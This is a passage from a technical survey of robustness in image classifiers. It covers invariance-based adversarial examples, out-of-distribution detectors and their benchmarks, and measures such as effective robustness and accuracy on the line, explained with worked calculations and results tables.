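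Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the log loss. Let $I(y;z)$ be the mutual information, the number of bits that $z$ reveals about the label $y$. Since the network loses nothing,

$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Ordinary training increases only $I(y;z_s)$, the mutual information between the label $y$ and the class scores $z_s$. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, so the label carries 1 bit of information, and in the training data either the animal's shape or the texture of its coat is enough to identify it with certainty. If the class scores depend on texture alone, $I(y;z_s)$ is already at its maximum of 1 bit, so training does not require them to depend on shape as well. Someone can then edit an image of a cow to give it a camel's shape without affecting the scores, as long as the coat stays the same.

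Their remedy is to train a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, while training the main network to make this classifier fail. In the example, the network would have to remove the information about shape from $z_n$. They prove that the class scores then keep all the information about the label after a shift, provided that the shift doesn't make $z_n$ informative and that $z_s$ and $z_n$ don't reveal more together than separately. However, the classifier may still use this information incorrectly when shape and texture disagree.

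### Why one distance limit can't prevent both errors

If a change can be of any size, invariance-based examples are trivial to find. Given an image of an 8, any other digit that the model mislabels as an 8 will do. Tramèr and colleagues therefore consider only images $x^*$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified image $x$. They define two kinds of adversarial example:

- **Sensitivity-based:** $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$.
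- **Invariance-based:** $f(x^*) = f(x)$, although $O(x^*)$ is a different class from $O(x)$ and is not the garbage class $\bot$.

The definition of sensitivity-based examples assumes that no change within $\varepsilon$ alters the correct answer. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that standard adversarial training relies on the same assumption. To see how it can fail, let

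$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{O(x), \bot\}\}$$

be the size of the smallest change that turns $x$ into another class. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs with the same correct answer than to any input with a different one. If the distance is misaligned at $x$, some image $x_1$ with the same correct answer is at least as far from $x$ as the nearest image $x_2$ of another class.

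Suppose a developer trains the model to keep its answer everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, $x_1$ lies outside the protected region and the model may get it wrong. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, $x_2$ lies inside the region, and a model that meets the training goal will give it the same label as $x$. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the pixels by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Robustness at a radius of 19 would make the network call the pineapple a goldfinch, while a smaller radius would not protect it against the noise.

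This argument is about the training goal and doesn't show that every model must make one of the errors. The oracle makes neither, and a model could label both the noisy goldfinch and the pineapple correctly. But requiring a model to give the same answer within a fixed radius can't specify that behaviour.

Finding an aligned distance to use instead would already solve the task, as Tramèr and colleagues show. A nearest-neighbour classifier using that distance would need only one labelled example of each class, so ten labelled digits would be enough to classify all the others. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance, which is 0 between two inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

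### The experiment with handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST. For each of 100 random test digits, a program slightly rotated, shifted, slanted and resized training images from other classes, then searched them for a close match. It altered the test digit to resemble the match, under one of two kinds of limit. Under the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts changed pixels, it kept only the clusters of changes that seemed necessary. The successful examples differed from the original digits in about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the program could change every pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

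Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. At least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 images altered under the $\ell_0$ norm, 21 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, and 37 under the $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.4. Hand editing succeeded 88% of the time at the 0.4 limit. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

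One network has a certificate of robustness, a proof that for 87% of test digits it gives the correct original label however the pixels change within the limit of 0.4. On the automated examples, its answers matched people's about 60% of the time (Tramèr and colleagues give both 60% and 63%) and matched the original label 96% of the time. On the hand-made examples, its answers matched people's only 12% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even when the changes make people see a different digit.

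Other networks showed the same pattern. The table gives results as percentages for a limit of 0.3. ABS compares an image with a learned model of each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same after making every pixel black or white.

| Network | Keeps the original label under the worst noise found | Agrees with people when the digit has changed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 33 |
| ABS | 8 | 14 |
| Binary-ABS | 77 | 0 |
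| Adversarial training | 92 | 0 |

The last column covers only successful attacks, so it is probably based on a few dozen images at most, and small differences mean little. But the undefended network also did best under the other limits.

The side effect can also extend beyond the limit used in training. A network trained against noise of up to 0.3 had almost no protection at 0.4, where it kept the original label for only 7% of digits, compared with 92% at 0.3. But a network trained with a limit of 0.2 was already worse than the undefended one at recognising digits that someone had altered by 0.3 or more. A cautious choice of $\varepsilon$ reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

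### Why ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the problem

Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can be excessively invariant and still score well on test data. Suppose a hidden variable $z$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The input has a feature $x_1 = z/2$, whose sign is the correct answer, and a feature $x_2$ that equals $z$ with probability

$$\frac{1 + 1/k}{2}$$

and $-z$ otherwise. If $k = 100$ for all the inputs that people could label, $x_2$ matches the answer only 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. But data sets usually leave out odd cases. If this lowers $k$ to 1.02, $x_2$ matches the answer 99% of the time.

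The rule "answer with the sign of $x_2$" is then 99% accurate on both the training and the test data, and its answer stays the same under any change of less than 1 in each feature. But a change of slightly more than 0.5 in $x_1$ reverses the correct answer without changing the rule's answer. Testing can't reveal this failure because the test data came from the same selection process as the training data. Similarly, in MNIST, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8, although it would presumably be a poor guide for handwriting in general.

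Data augmentation can help if the developer knows which features don't matter. Randomising $x_2$ in the example forces the model to use $x_1$. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large amounts of noise still did worse than an undefended network.

These results date from 2020 and come from MNIST, a very simple data set. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was the only vision data set on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large pixel changes. A network can show this kind of excessive invariance only if the range of changes it withstands around an image reaches another class, and the ranges achieved on photographs were too small. They expected the problem to appear on photographs once training improved. As early evidence, they cite work in which changes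 of 32/255 per pixel could turn one class into another. Some defences for small photographs already aimed to withstand changes of that size.

*Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) finds a similar effect in a task that needs no human labellers. Its models predict which edges of a graph belong to a tree, and an exact oracle supplies the correct answer before and after each edit. Some edits attached a small extra piece to the graph and changed the correct answer. In 179 to 354 of 1,000 graph pairs, depending on the model and random seed, the ordinarily trained model responded to the change and the invariance-trained model didn't. The reverse happened in only 6 to 16 pairs.

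The choice of edit mattered a great deal. With edits inside the original graph, the two training methods gave almost the same rate of correct responses, so a researcher who tested only those edits would have concluded that the training improved invariance with no drawback. The task is narrow, but the result is strong evidence that excessive invariance isn't limited to MNIST or to cases where human labels are unreliable.

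*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies attacks that change an image greatly while the model confidently keeps its original answer. If people can no longer tell what the image shows, the model should decline to answer, so these images can also be used to test OOD detectors. Earlier papers on this attack hadn't done this.

### Accepting new styles and rejecting new classes

A typical out-of-distribution (OOD) detector computes a score from a classifier's output or internal features and rejects inputs whose score fails a threshold. The classic tests take images of known classes from the same source as the training data and images of new classes from other sources. A detector can therefore do well by responding to any difference in appearance. In use, it may reject a cow on a beach as well as a tapir, even though cow is a known class and only tapir is new.

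*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) adds familiar classes in unfamiliar styles to the test. A detector should accept these along with ordinary test images, and reject new classes whether or not they resemble the training data. The paper's digit benchmark uses MNIST for training. The detector should also accept house numbers from street photographs and digits from mail, but reject letters, clothing, textures, objects and scenes.

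The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random image from a familiar class gets a higher familiarity score than a random image from a new class. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows the AUROC for four detectors, first with only MNIST digits as the familiar images and then with the restyled digits added.

| Detector | Letters, MNIST only | Letters, full spectrum | Clothing, MNIST only | Clothing, full spectrum |
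|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability (MSP) | 88.8 | 32.5 | 99.4 | 39.7 |
| Energy | 99.7 | 25.5 | 99.9 | 37.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 88.4 | 79.1 | 99.7 | 60.4 |
| SEM | 99.5 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 80.2 |

The energy detector, which combines the scores for all classes into one number, shows how severe the failure is. MNIST supplies 10,000 of the 45,330 familiar images in the full test, or 22%. AUROC averages over pairs of images, so if the same network produced both results, its value $a$ for restyled digits against letters satisfies

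$$0.22 \times 99.7 + 0.78\,a \approx 25.5,$$

which gives about 4 or 5%. The detector therefore almost always rated a letter as more familiar than a house number or a postal digit.

SEM, the detector proposed by Yang and colleagues, tries to remove the effect of style. Suppose a network's features consist of semantic features $x_s$ and style features $x_n$ that are independent. Then $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$, so

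$$\ln p(x_s) = \ln p(x) - \ln p(x_n).$$

They estimate $p(x)$ from the network's last layer, and the style term $p(x_n)$ from the mean and spread of its first-layer features. The style estimate alone scores 99.8% for letters and 99.9% for clothing in the classic test, so a detector can do well on that test without using content at all.

The independence assumption is doubtful for cows and pastures, and style can be useful evidence. In a test on chest X-rays that counted X-rays from other hospitals as familiar, SEM scored 99.5% at rejecting CT scans, compared with 11.3% for MSP. But it scored only 52.5%, close to guessing, at rejecting small photographs of animals and vehicles, while Mahalanobis distance scored 77.1%.

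Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended the full-spectrum test to ImageNet, adding corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs to the familiar images. The test was difficult for all the detectors they tried. They also found that training a network on altered images can make new classes easier to detect. In the ordinary ImageNet test, for example, training with AugMix raised the AUROC of a detector called ASH from 78.2% to 82.2% on the harder new classes.

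### What ImageNet-OOD found

*ImageNet-OOD* separates new content from new appearance to find out what detectors respond to. Its images come from a larger collection that used the same sources and procedures as the ImageNet training photographs. It excludes categories that contain ImageNet classes or fall within them. The remaining categories were then checked for 20 hours to remove pairs that people can't reliably tell apart, such as violas and violins. This left 31,807 images in 637 new classes. *ImageNet-OOD* also excludes all living things because the collection's hierarchy for them was inconsistent, so the results may not hold for a new animal such as a tapir.

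They compared these images with ImageNet-R, which shows familiar ImageNet classes in other forms, such as paintings and toys. A separate network measured how far each image was from its nearest training photograph. At equal distances, three recent detectors were better at flagging the restyled familiar objects than the new ones. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier 98% confident that it was an ostrich. The ViM detector rated the photograph as more familiar than over 99% of the new-class images before the zoom, but more familiar than 62% of them afterwards.

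Detectors were also biased when attached to networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% for the new classes, but the detectors tended to flag blurred photographs as unfamiliar and accept noisy ones. So some of their response to image quality doesn't come from what the network has learned.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. OpenImage-O is an earlier set of new classes from a different source. In the last column, the task is to flag every image the classifier gets wrong, including all images of new classes.

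| Detector | OpenImage-O against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet | ImageNet-OOD against restyled ImageNet classes | Errors, ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 | 86.9 |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8 | 80.7 | 36.3 | 84.8 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 | 83.1 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 | 82.5 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 | 81.0 |

MSP is the simplest and oldest of these methods. ASH-B beat it by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but did not beat it on ImageNet-OOD, where the largest improvement by any detector was 0.9 points. This suggests that much of the apparent progress came from detecting that the photographs had a different source. When the familiar images were restyled, every detector did worse than guessing, and the newer ones did worse than MSP.

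MSP was also the best at finding errors. The researchers found that Max-Logit, which uses the highest class score before its conversion to a probability, was no better than MSP at giving new classes low scores, but gave higher scores to images from familiar classes that the classifier had got wrong. This slightly improved its result for new classes, because those images belong to familiar classes, but made the classifier's errors harder to find.

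### Whether detectors answer the right question

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the more basic objection that detectors built on ordinary classifiers don't measure whether an input belongs to any of the known classes, which is what a developer who wants to detect new classes needs to know. Some measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data. Others, including MSP, measure whether the classifier is uncertain which of its labels to choose.

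A classifier trained to separate cows, camels and horses needs to learn only the features that distinguish them, and a tapir may match a horse on all of those features. If it does, any score computed from the features will be the same for both animals. This is another case of excessive invariance, except that the correct response here is to decline to classify the animal. In one experiment, a network was trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%, barely above chance.

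To estimate how well the features could separate ImageNet photographs from new classes, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features of both. The classifier had information about the new classes that a real detector would lack, yet its AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect, even with features from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. The paper calls this error irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better with the same features.

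Choosing which features to use is a more practical difficulty. Keeping only the most useful directions in the feature space raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by over 10 points on average. But the best directions for detecting one set of new classes made others harder to detect, and a developer doesn't know in advance which new classes will appear.

A classifier can be unsure about familiar images and confident about unfamiliar ones, so its uncertainty can mislead a detector. A photograph of several familiar objects may leave the classifier unsure which one to name, even though the photograph comes from the training distribution. Detectors separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers were also as confident about close-ups of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet photographs.

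One of the paper's examples is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag over 95% of examples from another data set, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so by the standard of full-spectrum detection the model should try to answer these examples.

The paper also considers several proposed remedies:

- **Measuring uncertainty about the network's weights.** This uncertainty shrinks as the amount of training data grows, but more photographs of cows, camels and horses don't make tapirs any less new.
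- **Adding an "other" class.** A network learned to distinguish keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.
- **Modelling the probability of the input.** Suppose familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and new data have mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The familiar density is equally low at 3 and $-3$. But the ratio of the new density to the familiar one is $e^{2x-2}$, which is about 55 at 3 and 0.0003 at $-3$. A detector that knows only the familiar density can't tell that 3 is suspicious and $-3$ is not.

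These arguments show that no such detector can be reliable for every possible new class, but detectors that measure uncertainty about the label can still be useful. MSP's AUROC of 80% on ImageNet-OOD is well above chance. This uncertainty is also a sensible thing to measure if a developer mainly wants to send likely mistakes to a person.

Improving detection can also make a model worse at handling familiar classes. In outlier exposure, a developer trains the network to be uncertain about images from other classes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on small photographs, the method raised the AUROC for similar-looking new classes from 88.0% to 94.8%. The 2025 critique, which followed their setup, found that outlier exposure also reduced accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift by over 10%. The critique therefore advises developers to decide whether a model should handle a shift or flag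 it.

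## How out-of-distribution generalisation is measured

A developer who wants a model to handle a shift, not just flag it, needs to know how accurate the model will be after the shift. The average error $\mathrm{err}_Q(f)$ measures this for any new distribution $Q$, but the developer rarely has labelled data from the $Q$ the model will be used on. Researchers therefore use public test sets as substitutes, which differ mainly in how closely they resemble the training data.

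### What each kind of test holds fixed

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 29 such test sets in *ODP-Bench*. The table shows five common designs, with sizes from their list.

| Design | Example | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic corruption | ImageNet-C: 50,000 photographs under 19 corruptions, each at 5 levels of severity | Each photograph's content and label | Image quality |
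| Re-collection | ImageNet-V2: three sets of 10,000 photographs | The classes and, as far as possible, the collection procedure | The photographs and small details of the procedure |
| New renderings | ImageNet-R: 30,000 images | 200 of the ImageNet classes | The medium, such as a painting or a toy |
| Held-out domain | PACS: 9,991 images in four styles | The seven classes | The style, one of which is absent from training |
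| Natural shift | Camelyon17, from the WILDS collection: 85,054 tissue images from a new hospital | The question, which is whether the tissue contains a tumour | Staining, imaging and anything else that differs between hospitals |

Corruption tests allow the cleanest comparison. Every altered photograph has an original with the same content, so if accuracy falls on the blurred copies, the blur is the cause. But results on corruptions are a poor guide to natural shifts. Yu and colleagues tested ten algorithms that predict, without using labels, how well a model will do on new data. Most worked well for synthetic corruptions but generally failed for natural shifts. Dong and colleagues note that WILDS also reported large accuracy losses on natural shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic tasks.

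*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a study of how accuracy before and after a shift are related, discusses whether the images in re-collected test sets are simply harder. People do about equally well on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on its re-collected versions, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 do worse on the new ones. Networks trained only on ImageNet, which were not fitted to CIFAR-10, also lost accuracy, but less. So part of the drop probably comes from fitting peculiarities of the old set, and part from images that are harder for networks but not for people.

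ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Choosing among 200 labels is easier than choosing among 1,000, so a fair comparison also restricts the model to those 200 labels when testing it on ordinary photographs.

Natural shifts are the closest to what users encounter, but also the hardest to interpret. In a WILDS test on satellite images, for example, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. Many things may have changed, and a fall in accuracy doesn't show which changes mattered. It is also debatable whether sets such as ImageNet-C are still out of distribution for models trained on much of the web.

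### Why test data must not guide the choice of model

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose among the versions of a model that a researcher trains. Choosing by accuracy on the test domain makes the reported result too high, partly through luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 versions are each 60% accurate on the test domain, and a researcher measures each one on 500 images. The standard error is

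$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{500}} \approx 2.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If the 20 measurement errors are independent, the highest score will be about 64% on average, even though no version is truly better than 60%. In practice the versions make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller.

A larger test set reduces the role of luck, but choosing a network by its test accuracy still inflates the score. With the coloured digits, a researcher without test data would choose a network that relies on colour and scores 10% on the test set, while one who looked at test accuracy would choose a network that relies on shape and scores 75%. The 65-point difference comes from using the test labels to choose the network, not from a better training method.

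Information about the test domain can also leak in through pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) recommends reducing this leakage by starting from networks pretrained on unlabelled images. It also recommends testing every method on several domains.

Averaging results over several domains can hide a failure in one of them, such as the set of coloured digits in which the relation between colour and label is reversed. In an experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), adding another domain with a reversed relation brought standard algorithms' worst result much closer to the median. The difficulty of a test domain therefore depends on which domains the model trained on.

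### From raw drop to effective robustness

The simplest measure is the raw drop in accuracy,

$$\mathrm{drop}(f) = \mathrm{acc}_P(f) - \mathrm{acc}_Q(f),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}$ is 1 minus the error. A small drop is not enough to make a model good, since a model that guesses at random has a drop of zero.

For ImageNet-C, the usual measure is the mean corruption error:

$$\mathrm{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(f_0)}.$$

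Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of corruptions, usually 15 of the 19, and $E_{s,c}$ is the error under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The reference network $f_0$ is normally AlexNet, from 2012. Suppose a network's average error is 60% for blur and 20% for changes in brightness, while the reference network's is 80% and 40%. The ratios are 0.75 and 0.5, so the mean corruption error over these two is 62.5%. Dividing by the reference error keeps corruptions that are hard for every network from dominating the result. However, a network that makes fewer mistakes on clean images will usually also make fewer on corrupted ones, so a low value needn't mean the network is unusually robust to corruption.

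Worst-group accuracy is

$$\min_g\, \mathrm{acc}_g(f),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_g$ is the accuracy in group $g$. It reveals failures that an average would hide, but the worst group is often small. In Yu and colleagues' list, the worst group of the celebrity faces, mostly blond men, has only 180 test images. If a model's accuracy on them is 85%, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 points either way. For the 642 images in the worst group of Waterbirds, an accuracy of 90% has an interval of about 2 points either way. Differences of a few tenths of a point between methods on these benchmarks therefore mean very little.

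Effective robustness compares a model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead us to expect:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_Q(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_P(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is a curve fitted to many models trained only on the ordinary training data. Researchers usually fit a straight line after applying the probit transform $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts an accuracy into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

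For an example with invented numbers, suppose the line for ordinary models is

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = 0.9\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) - 0.4.$$

Model A is 84.1% accurate on ordinary data and 75.0% on shifted data. The line predicts $0.9 \times 1 - 0.4 = 0.5$, which corresponds to 69.1%, so its effective robustness is 5.9 points. Model B is 97.7% accurate on ordinary data and 90.0% on shifted data. The line predicts $0.9 \times 2 - 0.4 = 1.4$, or 91.9%, so its effective robustness is $-1.9$ points. Model B has the smaller raw drop, 7.7 points compared with 9.1, but it does worse on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy predicts. It is still the better choice for the shifted data, because its accuracy there is higher. Effective robustness is more useful for judging whether a training method adds something beyond ordinary accuracy.

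### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy fairly well. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 trained models, from deep networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. For each pair of data sets, they plotted every model's shifted accuracy against its ordinary accuracy, both on the probit scale, and fitted a line. The table gives some results, where $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line explains.

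| Training data and shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, re-collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, re-collected version | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, new cameras (pretrained networks) | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, new cameras (networks trained from scratch) | 63 | 0.536 |

This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing a network's size moved models only along the line, but pretraining on other data sometimes moved them off it. On the camera-trap images, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from those trained from scratch, possibly because ImageNet shows animals and objects from more viewpoints.

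Some shifts didn't follow the pattern. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance for this task, to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images independently at each pixel. It rose to 0.93 when the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the images.

They offer a simple model of why lines occur. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let inputs with label $y$ follow a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector $\theta$ of length 1 then has an accuracy of $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$. Suppose the shift changes the mean to $y(\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta)$ and the standard deviation to $\gamma\sigma$, where $\Delta$ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction and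 $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Substituting the new values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_Q) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_P) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one. With $d = 100{,}000$, the typical size of $\theta\cdot\Delta$ is about 0.003, so all the classifiers lie almost exactly on a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. But this requires the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary who knows $\theta$ chooses $\Delta = -\theta$, then $\theta\cdot\Delta = -1$ and that classifier can fall far below the line. The reversal of a spurious feature is a similar case, because ordinary training gives weight to that feature.

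Researchers often take accuracy on the line as evidence that spurious features rarely matter in practice, according to *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). If models became more accurate on ordinary data by exploiting such features, they should lose accuracy when the features stopped working, and the line should slope downwards. Miller and colleagues concluded only that raising ordinary accuracy reliably raised accuracy after many shifts, and left open whether this was the best way to do it.

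The inference is weak because a rising line shows only how models compare with one another. Suppose every model labels a fifth of the images by background alone, and these labels are all correct on ordinary data but all wrong after the shift. If a model gets a share $r$ of the other images right in both cases, its accuracy is $0.2 + 0.8r$ before the shift and $0.8r$ after it. The models form a perfect rising line when their accuracies are plotted directly, yet each model's accuracy falls by 20 points because it relies on the background.

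### When a test can reveal reliance on spurious features

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make a different objection in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that the usual test sets show accuracy on the line because the spurious features in them still predict the label well enough after the shift. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on such features. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states informally that the spurious correlation must either reverse or have a sufficiently lower signal-to-noise ratio after the shift.

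A small calculation shows what "sufficiently" means. Suppose an animal's shape gives a measurement $x_1 = y + \text{noise}$, and the background gives $x_2 = my + \text{noise}$, where both noises are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. In the training data, $m = 1$. The best rule there is to answer with the sign of $x_1 + x_2$, which is right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 92.1%. A rule that uses only shape is right 84.1% of the time, before and after any change in $m$. If $m$ changes to $m'$, the accuracy of the rule that uses both becomes

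$$\Phi\left(\frac{1 + m'}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

| Strength of the background signal after the shift, $m'$ | Shape and background | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no shift) | 92.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.6 | 87.1% | 84.1% |
| 0 | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| −1.0 | 50.0% | 84.1% |

The rule that ignores the background scores higher only if $m'$ is below $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. With $m' = 0.6$, the background has become much less reliable, but a benchmark would still rank the rule that uses it higher. A researcher looking for training methods that ignore backgrounds would then reject a method that does.

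*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays that learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. Such a model could miss patients who haven't yet been treated. Testing it at another hospital wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because diagnosed patients there may have tubes just as often.

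Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited leading OOD data sets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found accuracy on the line in most of them. According to their theory, the line disappears whenever the conditions hold, so these data sets don't meet them. They call such data sets misspecified for testing robustness to spurious features. This could help to explain why ERM did so well on DomainBed. They recommend choosing data sets without accuracy on the line and not averaging results across data sets. They also suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can break correlations that normally hold.

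The other data sets are still useful despite the audit. If accuracy on a hospital's images follows the line, the hospital can sensibly choose the model with the highest ordinary accuracy. The absence of a line also doesn't prove that a test targets spurious features, since Miller and colleagues eliminated the line just by adding pixel noise.

Noisy labels can affect the line too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) examine the dangers of noisy data for OOD generalisation in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. The coloured digits show one way in which noise can reverse the pattern. Consider a range of models that answer by colour for a share $t$ of the images and by shape for the rest. With 25% of the labels flipped, as in the original data, the models' percentage accuracies are

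$$\text{training distribution: } 75 + 10t, \qquad \text{test distribution: } 75 - 65t.$$

Using colour more often raises the first figure and lowers the second, so the line slopes downwards. If no labels are flipped but colour agrees with the label as often as before, shape is always right, and the accuracies become

$$\text{training distribution: } 100 - 15t, \qquad \text{test distribution: } 100 - 90t.$$

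Both figures now fall as $t$ rises, so the line slopes upwards. These models show accuracy on the line even though colour is as unreliable in the test set as before and relying on it lowers accuracy there even more.

### Subsets on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues looked for hidden failures inside test sets that show accuracy on the line. Their method, OODSelect, starts by training hundreds or thousands of varied models on the ordinary training data and recording which test images each one labels correctly. It then searches for a subset of the shifted test data on which the more accurate models do worse. If $s_j$ is 1 when the subset includes image $j$ and 0 otherwise, the problem is

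$$\min_{s}\; \mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_P,\; \mathrm{acc}_Q^{\,s}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j s_j = S,$$

where the correlation is across models, on the probit scale, and $\mathrm{acc}_Q^{\,s}$ is accuracy on a subset of size $S$. There are far too many subsets to check them all. The search therefore lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty for missing the target size, and improves the values step by step by gradient descent.

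For each of five tests, the table shows the largest subset found with a correlation of $-0.3$ or lower. The last column gives the rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less.

| Test | Size of subset | Share of test set | Correlation, full test set | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 | 77% | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
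| Toxic online comments | 25,000 | 47% | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 35,000 | 27% | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 60,000 | 41% | 0.80 | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Camera traps | 1,500 | 25% | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |

For PACS, with sketches as the test domain, the largest such subset was only 6% of the images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlation, but this isn't true for hospital 5. The subset's rank correlation there is positive, so the reversal seems to depend on a few models with unusual accuracies.

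The chest X-rays are their main case. They trained 1,800 models on four collections of X-rays to predict whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Smaller subsets showed much stronger reversals than the one in the table. For example, the correlation was $-0.99$ with 30,000 images. A change in the balance of labels can't explain this pattern, since 39% of the images in the 55,000-image subset had no abnormality, compared with 38% in the full test set.

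They also compared the patients in the subset with those in the full set, and found statistically significant differences in sex, race, medical devices and some pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs. They report that one pleural category made up 68% of images in the subset and 61% overall. They conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions, but a modest difference in prevalence isn't enough to support that claim. A direct test would calculate the correlation for all patients with such a condition, whether or not OODSelect had picked them.

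Most of the other data sets lack patient records or similar information, so the evidence that their subsets are coherent is that subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would. This shows that the selection is stable, but not that the images share a property people could name. In the camera-trap data, the selected pictures seem to include more partly hidden animals and infrared shots. However, AI models gave inconsistent answers when the researchers asked them what distinguished the subsets.

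### How much the selected subsets prove

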